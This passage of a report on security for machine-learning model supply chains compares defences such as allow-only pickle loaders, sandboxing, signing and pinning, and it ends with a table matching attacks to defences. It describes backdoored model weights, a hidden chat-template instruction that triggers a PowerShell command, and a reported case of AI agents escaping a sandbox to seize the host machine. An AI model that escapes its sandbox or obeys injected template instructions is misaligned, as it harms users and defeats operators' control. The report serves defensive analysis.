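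PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in the test and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8 per cent). PyTorch's loader also blocked all the malicious models but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3 per cent). Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall failed to load, 44 came from two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO and failed because YOLO models refer to the same functions by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 harmless models from the other 14 libraries.

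A hospital couldn't yet use PickleBall without extra work. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse it. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers know of no such attack. PickleBall restricts only pickle instructions, so it has no effect on custom loading code, chat templates or backdoors in the weights.

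### Sandboxing

A sandbox can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. The hospital could load its summariser in a container that holds no passwords, can't read other files and has no network connection. A malicious pickle would still run, but there would be little for it to steal and no way to send it out. The same container would also restrict a malicious package or custom loading code.

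How well a sandbox protects the user depends on what it restricts. The fake Llama model of November 2026 sent stolen keys to Hugging Face, so a sandbox that allowed connections to the hub would have let them out. Downloading the files first and disconnecting the network before loading them would be safer. Code can also escape from a sandbox. In July, the agents that ran commands in Hugging Face's dataset processor went on to take control of the underlying machine. Participants in the 2024 meeting said that sandboxing works poorly for languages in which a program can create and run new code while running, which Python allows.

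A sandbox also has to let the model's output through, so it won't stop a backdoored summariser from leaving out a patient's allergies. Isolation helps more with an AI agent that runs commands, because commands triggered by a hidden instruction can reach only what is inside the sandbox.

It is usually simpler to refuse to run custom loading code, since Siddiq and colleagues found that very few models come with any.

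### Who should bear the burden?

Most of these defences are optional, and people disagree about whether hubs, library authors or users should be responsible for them.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) makes the case for having hubs sign models. In the Kaggle test, users uploaded models in the usual way, and the site signed each one under the uploader's identity, checked the signature and displayed the result, so nobody had to learn about keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues' measurements support this approach. Maven Central requires signatures and has them on nearly every file, while signing on PyPI declined after the registry stopped encouraging it. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing. But a requirement alone doesn't ensure that signatures are valid. Only 73 per cent of Maven Central's were valid in 2023, compared with all of those on Docker Hub, where special software handles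 the signing.

If a hub signs models for its users, attackers who controlled both its files and its identity system could replace a model and give it a valid signature in the author's name. Sigstore's public log would record the signature, but someone would have to notice it. Signing with a key that the hub never holds gives better protection against a compromised hub, but requires more work from publishers.

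Library authors set the defaults that apply when a user does nothing. PyTorch's default loader now protects people who have never heard of pickle, except where a library such as flair turns the protection off. Kellas and colleagues suggest that library authors could generate a PickleBall list for each release and distribute it with the library. This would take less effort than having every user inspect every model.

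Relying on users to protect themselves has worked badly. Hardly any of the projects that Hinds and Kammel analysed pinned their models to a specific version, and few users could judge which extra functions are safe to allow in PyTorch's loader. OpenSSF wants people to check signatures whenever they deploy or build on a model, but this is realistic only if their software does it automatically.

The evidence therefore suggests that hubs and library authors should take most of the responsibility for security, because they can protect all their users with one change. Users still have to make some decisions themselves, because a hub can verify that an account belongs to IBM but has no way to check that the hospital meant to download IBM's model rather than a stranger's.

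### Which defence stops which attack

In the table below, "stops" means a defence blocks the usual forms of an attack when people use it properly. "Limits" means it blocks only some forms or reduces the damage. Signing and provenance share a column because both show where a file came from. The row for weight backdoors covers only backdoors that were in the model before its release.

The two Mir2k models of November 2026 illustrate the row for hidden templates. Pinning would have helped people who had chosen the commit from before 26 November, when the template was still clean, but not those who arrived later. A signature would reveal that a stranger had edited a signed model's template, but Mir2k could have signed its own. A bill of materials would not have helped, because there was no public list of malicious models to compare it with. A data-only format leaves the template in a separate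 text file, which an allow-only loader doesn't examine. A sandbox would have confined the PowerShell command if an agent had run it there, but not if the user had copied it to another window. Comparing the template with the original developer's would have exposed the added instruction, but this is not a standard software defence.

| Attack | Pinning | Signing or provenance | Bill of materials | Data-only format | Allow-only loader | Sandbox |
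|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Code in a model file | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Stops | Stops | Limits |
| Custom loading code | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Hidden template | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
| Weight backdoor | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits |
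| Impostor account | Limits | Limits | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Hub compromise | Limits | Stops, if the hub doesn't hold the key | Does nothing | Limits | Limits | Limits |
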